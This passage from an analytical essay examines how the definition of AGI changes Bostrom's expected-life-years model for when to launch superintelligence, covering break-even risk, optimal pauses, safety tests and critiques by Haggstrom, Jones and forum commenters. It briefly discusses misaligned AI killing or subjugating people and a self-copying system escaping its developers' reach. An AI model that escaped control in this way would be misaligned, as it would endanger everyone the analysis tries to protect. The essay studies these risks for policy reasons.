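A decision about AI can often avoid the problem. Alpha can't, because he cares about his own survival and it is vague whether Omega's survival is his. But someone deciding whether to launch a machine cares about its effects. The name makes no difference, as with the heart patient's operation, so she can describe the machine without deciding whether it is AGI. She may still be torn between her own values, and Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* treats such conflicts as another kind of indeterminacy, but a definition of AGI wouldn't resolve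 them.

### Dropping the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a method for finding out whether a disagreement is only about words. Roughly, a dispute is verbal if it arises entirely because the two sides disagree about what a word means. Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue over whether the man has gone round the squirrel. They agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so once they distinguish two senses of "go round" they have nothing left to argue about.

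Chalmers's method is to ban the disputed word and have the two sides look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the facts; otherwise, it was probably verbal. He also suggests replacing an ambiguous word with two numbered ones, which in the example would be AGI₁ for the weaker machine and AGI₂ for the stronger.

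Suppose Ann thinks AGI is not worth launching and Ben thinks it is. They stop using the word, and Ann explains that she wouldn't accept a 10% risk of death for everyone to gain two years. Ben agrees. He explains that he would accept a 50% risk for the chance of living 200 years, and Ann agrees with that too. She meant AGI₁ and he meant AGI₂. But if Ann thinks the risk from AGI₂ is 90%, they do disagree about how dangerous that machine is.

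The method can also expose a false agreement. Ann and Ben might both sign a statement that developers should launch AGI once the risk is below 5%, but mean different machines by "AGI". Without the method, they would not discover the difference until one of the machines was ready.

The method has limits. Chalmers allows that a few words may be so basic that people who give them up can no longer express their disagreement. "AGI" isn't one of them, since people can talk about tasks, risks and years of life without it. Words also matter in their own right in a law or a contract, where somebody has to decide what counts as murder, for example. It is also easy to call a dispute verbal too soon. Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is verbal, the right response is to declare it over. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that arguments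 about which abilities are worth having are behind much of the dispute about AGI, and those arguments would continue without the word.

### Combining the benefits of one machine with the risks of another

The requirement to keep to one definition prevents the main error in claims of independence, which is to take the benefits of AGI from a stronger system and its risks from a weaker one.

Suppose the weaker machine has few medical uses, so it offers 32 years at a 10% risk, and the stronger machine offers 200 years at a 90% risk instead of 50%. Launching the weaker machine gives people an expected 28.8 years, and launching the stronger one gives them 20. Both are worse than the 30 years they already have, so the advice not to launch does not depend on the definition. Now suppose a promoter argues that AGI would let people live for 200 years and has only a 10% chance of killing them, so launching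 it is worth an expected 180 years. Each premise is true on some admissible definition, but no definition makes both true, because no machine in the example has both properties.

Opponents of AI can make the reverse mistake. If the weaker machine offers 50 years at a 10% risk and the stronger one offers 200 years at a 50% risk, both are worth launching. An opponent who combines the stronger machine's 50% risk with the weaker machine's 50 years gets an expected 25 years and concludes that neither is worth launching.

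When one word covers both machines, it is easy to combine the benefits of one with the risks of the other. Bostrom attributes the cures for ageing and disease to superintelligence, but he calls the danger that safety work would reduce "AGI risk". His formula doesn't mix the two, because it takes both figures from a single launch. But a reader could mix them by keeping his figure of 1,400 years and inserting an estimate of the risk from human-level AI. Numbered terms make the mistake obvious, because we can't decide whether to launch either machine by weighing the benefits of AGI₂ against the risks of AGI₁.

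The promoter could count the 200 years as a benefit of the weaker machine because it would soon build the stronger one, but would then have to count the stronger machine's risks too. With the promoter's figures, people would have to survive a 10% risk and then a 90% risk, which gives them a 9% chance of reaching the 200 years. If the stronger machine follows almost at once, launching the weaker one is worth an expected 18 years, less than either machine would be worth on its own.

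## How is the expected value of launching superintelligence calculated?

Bostrom first compares the life expectancy of people alive today if superintelligence is launched now with their life expectancy if it is never launched. He then asks whether it would be better to launch later, once safety work has lowered the risk.

### Launching now or never

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, and rounding. For life after a successful launch, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People who face a constant death rate of $m$ a year live another $1/m$ years on average, or about 1,400 years at this rate. He calls this estimate conservative because a superintelligence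 might also prevent many of the accidents and suicides that kill young people.

Suppose that an immediate launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once. People can then expect $(1-x) \times 1400$ years, which is more than 40 as long as

$$x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

This is the break-even risk. The general version also allows for the quality of life. Let $m_0$ be background mortality, the yearly death rate before a launch, and $m_1$ the death rate after a successful one. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is worth $q_0/m_0$ and launching now is worth $(1-x)\,q_1/m_1$, so launching is better if

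$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\, m_1}{q_1\, m_0}$$

The break-even risk rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good. Better quality raises the break-even risk only slightly because the extra years alone already bring it close to 100%.

The risk in these formulas is the chance that people die, not the chance that the AI is misaligned (pursues goals its makers didn't intend). A misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so Bostrom thinks that, on these assumptions, even a 100% chance of misalignment could be worth accepting.

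### Choosing a date

Like the heart patient, developers can wait. Let $t$ be the delay in years and $p_0$ the probability of catastrophe if they launch today. Each year of safety work reduces that probability by a fraction $g$, the rate of safety progress. Bostrom treats progress as continuous, so he converts $g$ into $r = -\ln(1-g)$. The risk after $t$ years is then $p(t) = p_0 e^{-rt}$. If $g$ is 20%, $r$ is about 0.223, and an initial risk of 20% falls to 16% after one year and 12.8% after two.

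Background mortality is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The number of years a person can expect to live is then

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\,\bigl(1-p_0e^{-rt}\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The left-hand term counts the years before the launch. In the other term, $e^{-m_0 t}$ is the person's chance of living to see the launch, the bracket is the chance that it goes well, and $1/m_1$ is the 1,400 years that follow. At the best date a slightly longer wait neither adds nor removes expected years, so the derivative is zero:

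$$E'(t) = \frac{e^{-m_0t}}{m_1}\Bigl[m_1 - m_0 + (m_0+r)\,p(t)\Bigr] = 0$$

The bracket is zero when the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

This is the immediate-launch threshold. If today's risk is already at or below $p^*$, people gain most from launching now. Otherwise developers should wait until the risk has fallen that far, which takes

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

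years. A more dangerous starting point means a longer wait, but the risk at launch is the same.

If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 20% a year, the threshold is 0.0243/0.248, or about 9.8%, and the risk reaches it after about 3.2 years.

| Delay | People still alive | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 1,120 |
| 1 year | 97.5% | 16% | 1,148 |
| 3.2 years | 92.3% | 9.8% | 1,169 |
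| 5 years | 88.2% | 6.6% | 1,159 |
| 10 years | 77.9% | 2.1% | 1,076 |

In the first year, safety work removes 4 percentage points of risk while about 2.5% of people die. Once the risk is below 10%, another year removes less than 2 points, so waiting longer does more harm than good. The best wait is 3.2 years, but waiting one year or five instead lowers life expectancy by less than 2%.

One of these assumptions makes the model favor launching too early. Bostrom sets the annual death rate at 2.5% because that gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. But he also writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now, so deaths are rarer at first and more common later. In the model, 22% of today's population dies within ten years, compared with about 8% at current death rates.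 The deaths in those early years are the ones that matter when choosing between launching now and launching a few years from now. Using 0.8% instead of 2.5% in the formula lengthens the best delay in the example from about three years to about eight, and lowers the risk at launch from 10% to about 3%. The break-even risk stays at 97% because it depends only on the average number of remaining years.

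### Why fast and slow safety progress both favour an early launch

The next table shows the best delay for other starting risks. Most of the entries are Bostrom's, and the 20% row comes from his formula. His table lists 14.3 years for a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year. This seems to be a mistake, since the formula gives 31.4 years, as a commenter on the forum version of the paper also found.

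| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 20% | Now | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years | 10.2 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

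Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If safety work reduces it by 1% a year, a year's delay removes half a percentage point of risk. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived a launch, so it is better to launch at once. If the risk falls by 90% a year, waiting is well worth it at first, but after 20 months there is hardly any risk left to remove. Long delays are best at intermediate rates, when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but slow enough to take years.

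If safety work achieves nothing, $r$ is zero and the immediate-launch threshold equals the break-even risk of 97%. Developers should then launch now or never, since waiting cannot help. Bostrom accepts this conclusion. Without discounting, it means launching immediately at a 95% risk if nobody can reduce that risk.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the 31st century the same weight as a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom allows for this with a yearly discount rate, $\rho$, of 3% in his middle case. The 1,400 years after a launch are then worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without one are worth about 18. The break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%, so if safety work achieves nothing, a 50% risk is no longer worth taking.

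He also lets life after the launch be better than life now. With both changes, a future without a launch is worth $A = q_0/(m_0+\rho)$, and the future that follows a successful launch is worth $C = q_1/(m_1+\rho)$. His threshold can be written as

$$p^* = \left(1-\frac{A}{C}\right)\times\frac{m_0+\rho}{m_0+\rho+r}$$

The term in brackets is the break-even risk. The fraction compares how fast waiting reduces the value of a successful launch, through deaths and discounting, with how fast safety work reduces the danger.

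A better life after the launch raises the bracket and so favours launching earlier. But the bracket can never exceed 1, so even an infinitely good future doesn't justify launching regardless of the risk. Discounting shrinks the bracket, because it reduces the value of distant years the most, but it enlarges the fraction, because impatient people dislike waiting for the benefits. The net effect is always a later launch if life is no better after the launch than before, but discounting can bring the launch forward if life afterwards is much better.

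The last refinement accounts for risk aversion. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin if heads doubled their remaining life and tails killed them immediately. He replaces the number of years $x$ with $u(x) = x^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, which makes each additional year worth less than the one before. He sets $\gamma$ at 0.26, a typical value in health economics studies. A risk-averse person has more reason to wait, because waiting secures the next few years, which are worth the most.

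Here is what each change does to the earlier example, in which a risk of 20% falls by 20% a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 3.2 years | 9.8% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 3.7 years | 8.7% |
| And life twice as good after the launch | 1.5 years | 14% |
| And risk aversion ($\gamma$ = 0.26) | 2.7 years | 11% |

The changes partly cancel out. But a $\gamma$ of 0.26 implies little caution. Someone with that value would refuse a bet with equal chances of immediate death and a life worth twice as much, but would accept it if the chance of death were below 40%. Many people would refuse even if the chance of death were far lower, and the studies behind the figure presumably asked about lives of ordinary length. If $\gamma$ were 1 or more, immediate death would be infinitely bad under this formula, and no risk of it would be acceptable.

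Some people think that a life of about seventy years is complete and that further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and agrees that it would make the best launch date significantly later. He rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people still value life, but it provides little evidence about the value of living past 800.

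### Pausing once AGI is available

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, and safety work may not proceed at a steady rate. Bostrom therefore divides the time before a launch into the wait until AGI is available, which he at first takes as given, and a pause after that, whose length somebody chooses. He assumes that safety work speeds up at the start of the pause, when researchers can run the real system in confinement and use it to help with the research. He also assumes that the work slows again as they solve the easier problems.

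| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Start of the pause | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | No limit | 2% |

In this version, the pause starts when full AGI first becomes technically deployable, so the result depends on what "AGI" means. A developer who called a weaker system AGI would pause too soon, before the fast progress begins.

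Suppose the risk that superintelligence would kill everyone if launched today is 50%, AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. The risk is 39% when AGI arrives. If the launch is then paused, the risk falls to 27% after 0.3 years and 20% a year later. Bostrom's best policy is to launch at that point, after a pause of 1.3 years, because further work would remove only about 1 percentage point a year. If the initial risk is 1%, there should be no pause. The longest pause in any of his standard cases is 6.3 years.

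He gives results for 56 combinations of initial risk and schedule, and 44 of them include a pause. In 32 of the 44, the pause ends when one of the assumed stages ends. We should expect this, since a sudden drop in the rate of progress is a natural time to stop waiting. But figures such as 3.6 months and 1.3 years therefore mostly repeat the stage lengths he put in, which he chose to illustrate the idea and did not measure. The case for a short pause depends on whether safety work will speed up when AGI arrives and then slow down again.

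Bostrom also lets the decision maker hurry the first stage. Suppose the initial risk is 20%, AGI is due in ten years, and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. The best plan is to get AGI immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. A year of safety work before AGI removes at most 1 percentage point of risk, which doesn't make up for the deaths during that year, whereas the early months of the pause remove much more. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". However, the only drawback of hurrying in this calculation is the lost years of safety work. If a rushed project also produced a more dangerous system, the advantage of hurrying could disappear.

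Another version adds safety tests. The developers don't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. They run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing the test. They launch sooner after passes and later after failures. In one case, with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, where AGI is available from the start, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. Tests that can't change the decision are worth nothing, so Bostrom adds that decision makers have to be willing to act on the results.

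Somebody also has to be able to pause. He is most comfortable with a leading developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which is too short for many of the pauses he recommends. A government ban or a treaty could last longer, but it could also push the work into military or secret programmes, or become permanent. He therefore says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

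### Whose lives count, and who decides?

These figures are averages, and the best launch date differs from person to person. In the example with a best delay of 3.2 years, the best choice for someone with ten years left to live is an immediate launch, while for someone with sixty years left it is a delay of almost five years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain from an earlier launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst-off should choose an earlier date.

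He mentions in a footnote that the catastrophe probability could instead stand for the expected share of people who die. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. If a launch were sure to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years, and the break-even rule would favour it over the 40 years people already have. Most of us would call that mass murder. A defender could reply that if nobody knows who will survive, each person faces the same gamble as before. But that defence fails if the likely survivors are known in advance, for instance because they are rich. The comparison also shows how large a risk the rule allows even in the original version, where each person accepts a 97% chance of death.

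The worst outcome in the model is death. One commenter on the forum version objects that AI might instead leave many people in inescapable servitude, for example if it obeys a few powerful people. An outcome worse than death would need a negative value in the calculation, which would lower the acceptable risk.

The most common complaint is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist, so the model gives no weight to the future generations that would be lost if a launch killed everyone. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the forum version, compares this to asking what someone should do if they don't want to die and don't mind killing others to avoid it. He argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Under the formula with these figures, such a gamble would have been worth taking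 if its chance of success was above about 3%, but not otherwise.

Bostrom replies that he doesn't claim this moral view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study complicated ethics one part at a time. His earlier papers did the same for the view that counts all possible future people. He adds that voters and governments pay little attention to people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka answers that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

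Another commenter tested how much the restriction matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for existing people is 8 months. If they make that sacrifice, the best delay becomes 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch to about 6%, and they could expect 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120. Because existing people lose little by waiting a few extra years, as the first table above shows, even a modest concern for future people would overturn the advice to hurry.

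The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, adds that living people want more than long and pleasant lives, and that many care about what happens after they die. He suspects that an ordinary person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI for the chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence.

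Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint on the forum, writing that the model leaves out the patient's own wishes about the surgery. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can help her make it. This fairly describes the purpose of a decision analysis. But the comparison with surgery is weakest on who may decide, because the heart patient risks only her own life, while whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's.

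Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that we should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows if only existing people count. The text provides some basis for this accusation. In the PDF of the paper, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that we would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while on the forum he writes only that it "becomes plausible". Kulveit predicted that others would quote the paper in the same way, using its careful calculations to support a vague feeling that AI should go faster. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

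## How does the result change when the threshold moves?

A higher bar for "AGI" or "superintelligence" means a more capable machine. Capability enters Bostrom's formulas through two numbers, life expectancy after launch and the initial probability of catastrophe. A more capable machine could probably do more for medicine, but would probably also be harder to stop if it turned against people. The added benefit favors launching sooner and the added danger favors waiting, so raising the bar could move the best launch date either way.

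### A machine that can do more for people

The first case assumes that moving the threshold changes only the benefit, while the risk starts at 20% and falls by 20% a year wherever the threshold is. Bostrom published the break-even risks for lifespans of 60 and 1,400 years. The other values in the table come from applying his formulas to other lifespans.

| Life expectancy after launch | Break-even risk | Immediate-launch threshold | Best delay | Expected years of life at that delay |
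|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 11% | 1.1% | 12.9 years | 43 |
| 60 years | 33% | 3.4% | 8.0 years | 55 |
| 200 years | 80% | 8.1% | 4.1 years | 170 |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 1,169 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 10.1% | 3.1 years | Unlimited |

The size of the benefit matters a lot when it is small. If the machine offers only 45 years of life, launching it today at a 20% risk gives people an expected 36 years, which is worse than the 40 they already have. They do best to wait almost 13 years, and even then gain only about three years of life. But once the machine offers a couple of centuries, increasing the benefit further hardly changes the best launch date. Doubling it from 1,400 to 2,800 years brings the launch forward by about 24 days.

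The threshold matters because a year's delay takes away a larger share of the life on offer when the launch offers more years. Each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing the launch. If the launch offers 45 years, she loses 1.1 expected years through that risk but gains the year of waiting, so her net loss is close to zero. If it offers 1,400 years, the same risk loses her 35 expected years, and she still gains only one. The net loss from a year's delay is 0.3% of the life on offer when the launch offers 45 years, 2% when it offers 200 and 2.4% when it offers 1,400. It can never exceed 2.5%, the chance of dying in that year. Once the loss is close to that limit, the result depends only on whether she is more likely to die before the launch or because of it, regardless of how long the survivors live.

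One commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper called the 1,400-year figure "pretty arbitrary" and expected lives after AGI to be vastly longer. The commenter may be right. A much shorter figure would change the advice about timing, but a longer one would barely affect it.

Bostrom's own break-even figures show that the result depends on the threshold. In his 60-year case, AI for some reason doesn't treat ageing, and he concludes that a launch would lengthen people's lives even at "fairly high levels of AI risk". A 33% chance of killing everyone fits that description, but the 11% for a 45-year machine fits it less well. His tables of launch dates, however, all assume 1,400 years. Using 60 years instead would have changed the best delay in the example above from about three years to eight.

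Better lives can make up for shorter ones. If life after the launch lasts 60 years but is ten times as good as life now, Bostrom's break-even risk is 93%, almost as high as for the machine that cures ageing. The effect of better lives on the best delay levels off too. In his version with a 3% discount rate, an initial risk of 50% and safety work that reduces it by 10% a year, the best delay is 11.3 years if life is no better after the launch, 6.7 years if it is twice as good and 4.1 years if it is ten times as good. By the same formula, an infinitely good life would shorten the delay only to 3.6 years.

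Discounting lowers the break-even risks a lot but changes the launch dates very little. At a rate of 3% a year, the five break-even risks in the table above become 5%, 15%, 36%, 44% and 45%, so they level off below 50%. An analyst who cares less about the distant future should therefore accept much less risk from any of these machines. The best delay grows by the same six months in every row, so the gaps between launch dates don't change.

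### A machine that is more dangerous

Now suppose that the benefit stays at 1,400 years and the initial risk changes, which leaves the immediate-launch threshold where it was. If the best policy is already to wait, multiplying the initial risk by $k$ lengthens the wait by

$$\frac{\ln k}{r}$$

years, where $r$ is the continuous rate of safety progress. When safety work cuts the risk by 20% a year, each doubling adds 3.1 years. The best delay is 3.2 years for an initial risk of 20%, 6.3 years for 40% and 9.4 years for 80%. A fivefold increase, from 20% to 100%, adds 7.2 years.

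Unlike the effect of benefits, this effect doesn't level off. Each doubling of the risk adds the same delay, until the probability reaches 100%. The length of that delay depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. Doubling the risk adds one year of waiting if the risk falls by 50% a year, and 6.6 years if it falls by 10% a year.

Below the threshold, the risk doesn't affect the launch date. Under the formula, machines with initial risks of 1% and 9% should both be launched immediately, even though the second is nine times as likely to kill everyone. Anyone who has to explain the decision to the public probably can't ignore that difference.

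### When both change

In practice, moving the threshold would change both the benefit and the risk. The next table gives the best delay for several combinations of the two, again assuming the risk falls by 20% a year.

| Life expectancy after launch | Initial risk 4% | 20% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 5.7 years | 12.9 years | 19.1 years |
| 60 years | 9 months | 8.0 years | 14.2 years |
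| 200 years | Now | 4.1 years | 10.3 years |
| 1,400 years | Now | 3.2 years | 9.4 years |

Suppose one expert uses "AGI" for a machine that offers 60 years at an initial risk of 4%, and another uses it for a machine that offers 1,400 years at a risk of 20%. The first should recommend waiting nine months and the second about three years. If the second machine's risk were 80%, the delay would be more than nine years. But if both machines had a 20% risk, the weaker one would need the longer delay.

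There is an exact rule for which effect is larger. Let $B$ be the break-even risk, $1 - m_1/m_0$. When waiting is worthwhile, the formula for the best delay can be rewritten as

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\left[\ln\frac{p_0}{B} + \ln\frac{m_0+r}{m_0}\right]$$

so if background mortality and safety progress stay the same, all that matters about the machine is the ratio of its initial risk to its break-even risk. The date doesn't move if both rise in the same proportion. It moves later if the initial risk rises faster.

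A machine that offers 1,400 years of life can be up to 2.9 times as dangerous as one that offers 60 without requiring a longer wait, because the break-even risk rises by that factor. Between 200 and 1,400 years, the break-even risk rises by a factor of only 1.2. Beyond 1,400 years, a 3% increase in the risk (from 20% to 20.6%, say) cancels out any further gain in lifespan.

The effect of raising the threshold therefore depends on where it already stands. Among fairly weak machines, a higher threshold could easily bring the best date forward, because the benefits are still growing quickly. Raising it among very strong machines will almost always push the date back if doing so adds any noticeable risk. Nobody knows which real systems these rows describe, but a machine at the level of the median adult and one that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts could easily be on different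 sides of this divide.

The stronger machine might also be harder to make safe, which would slow safety progress. That could lengthen the wait or, if progress became slow enough, make waiting pointless.

The danger people face while they wait also depends on where the bar is, because the systems just below it are already in use. Bostrom worries that near-AGI systems could spread the ability to make new bioweapons, control swarms of autonomous drones, undermine politics and people's grasp of what is true, or set off a major war. The higher the bar for AGI, the more of these systems people would live with before reaching it. Bostrom tests a case in which the death rate doubles once AGI is available. In one of his schedules, where AGI is available from the start, this shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to about half a year for an initial risk of 20%, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 for a risk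 of 80%.

He calls this effect fairly modest. It is much larger in the simpler formula, where doubling background mortality from the outset cuts the best delay from 3.2 years to five and a half months. In this example, the death rate before launch affects the launch date more than whether survivors live to 200 or to 1,400. So a claim that the threshold doesn't matter has to hold for the years before launch as well as for the machine people launch.

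### Gradual and sudden changes

The best launch date can depend on the definition, but using the wrong definition may do little harm. Suppose developers plan for a machine that offers 1,400 years of life, but theirs offers 200. They launch ten months too early, and people lose about four months out of 170 years of life. If they estimate the initial risk at 20% when it is 22%, they launch five months too early, and people lose eight months out of 1,157 years.

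These losses are small because life expectancy barely changes near the best date. If the benefits and dangers of AI grow gradually with its abilities, two definitions that describe nearly the same machine will recommend nearly the same date, and following either will give nearly the same result. In that case, an analyst can reasonably ignore small differences in wording.

The result is different if some ability makes AI much more dangerous all at once. Autonomous AI research is the usual candidate. Suppose the initial risk is 20% for a machine just short of this ability and 80% for one that has it, and "AGI" covers both. Developers may then assume the lower risk for a machine that has the ability. If they do, they will launch after 3.2 years, when the real risk is still 39%. People can then expect 790 years of life, more than a fifth below the 1,007 they could have expected if the developers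 had waited the right length of time.

The opposite mistake does less harm. Developers who wrongly assume a risk of 80% wait 9.4 years for a machine that needed only 3.2, and life expectancy falls by 7%, from 1,169 years to 1,088. Developers may also be unsure which machine they have, which is a different problem from choosing a definition. If they think the two equally likely, they can use the average risk of 50% in the formula, which gives a delay of 7.3 years, a year longer than the midpoint between the two delays.

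During the delay, developers might learn which machine they have, for instance from safety tests, but they can use that information only if they can still turn back. A jump in risk might be irreversible, because a system that could copy itself beyond its developers' reach might be dangerous as soon as it existed, even if nobody launched it. Bostrom applies his probability of catastrophe only at launch. If the danger begins when developers finish building the system, the completion date matters most, and the advice to get to AGI quickly and pause there could be badly wrong. How the threshold is defined therefore matters most near abilities like self-copying that could suddenly raise the risk, and matters little elsewhere.

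A sudden gain in benefits is less of a problem for timing. In the original example, developers who expect a cure for ageing but get a machine that leaves people with 60 years to live will launch almost five years too early, which loses people 1.7 years of life out of 55. But the gain could still reverse the decision to launch at all. If the risk is 50% and nobody can reduce it, the machine that cures ageing gives people 700 expected years and the other gives them 30, ten fewer than they would have without either machine.

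### AI that makes people richer

All these results measure a launch by the years of life it adds. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023; journal version 2024) instead asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In the working paper's first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, about five times the normal American rate, but each year of using it also carries a chance of killing everyone. Jones tries chances of 1% and 2%, and says both risk figures are "completely made up".

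People should stop using the AI when another year of growth is no longer worth the risk. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money. If another year of using the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk, they should stop when the multiple reaches 10.

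How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the same parameter $\gamma$ that Bostrom applies to years of life. If $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount. They should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

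If the risk is 2% a year, they should never use the AI, because today's multiple of six is already above the new stopping point of five. Doubling the risk therefore cuts the recommended period of use from 40 years to zero, but the period falls continuously between those two risk levels. With $\gamma$ at 1, it is nearly seven years at a yearly risk of 1.5% and reaches zero at about 1.7%. An analyst who compared only two risk levels, or only two definitions of AGI, could mistake a steep but continuous change for a sudden jump.

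Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's. Starting to use the AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction, and people should go ahead if that risk is below a cut-off. The AI may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In an extreme version, it makes people infinitely rich at once. Here are the highest risks worth taking.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
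|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does, because the good that money can do for someone has a limit and 10% growth already brings people fairly close to it. Benefits level off here too, but since unlimited money does not give a person a longer life, the cut-off levels off at a few per cent, whereas Bostrom's break-even risk approaches 100%.

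Longer life is different because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". We can check his figures against Bostrom's discounted formula. If the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and the effective discount rate is 1%, the break-even risk is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. So in the two lower rows of the table, almost all of the acceptable risk comes from the extra years rather than the extra wealth.

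This matters for definitions of AGI based on paid work, like the one in OpenAI's charter. A system could outperform people at most economically valuable work, and so make the economy grow much faster, without necessarily helping them live longer. If $\gamma$ is 2, people should accept a risk of about 5% from a system that only makes them richer and 29% from one that also halves the death rate. Both systems could be AGI under the charter. Jones thinks an AI capable of such growth would surely reduce mortality too, in which case the lower figure never applies. But new treatments might take far longer than new software to reach people, and until they did, people would be running the higher risk for only the economic benefit.

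Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts people who haven't been born yet. Whether giving their lives more weight raises or lowers the cut-off depends on what AI does for them. If AI brings only wealth, the cut-off falls. With infinite wealth and $\gamma$ at 2, discounting the future less lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, because all the future generations would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which means that the population grows faster forever when fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

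The cut-offs don't allow for waiting while researchers make the AI safer, an option that Houlden (2024) adds in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. According to an August 2025 correction, a coding error produced some of the original results on pausing, and the best policy does include a pause in some of those cases.

### If future generations count

In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom lists among earlier work on timing, the only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and reaches its full potential, so individual lifespans carry no weight. The model weighs state risk, the yearly danger from threats such as nuclear war, against transition risk, the one-off danger of deploying a superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) also treats the two risks separately.

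Waiting another year is worthwhile for humanity if it raises the chance of a successful deployment by a larger proportion than the chance that something else causes extinction that year. Suppose that other threats have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year and that safety work reduces the risk from AI by 10% a year. The best time for humanity to launch is then when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. For people who care only about their own survival, Bostrom's formula gives a threshold of about 19% at the same rate of progress. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delay is 29 years for humanity and eight months for people now alive. The gap is wide because about 2.5% of people die each year in Bostrom's model, while other threats have only a 0.1% chance of ending humanity.

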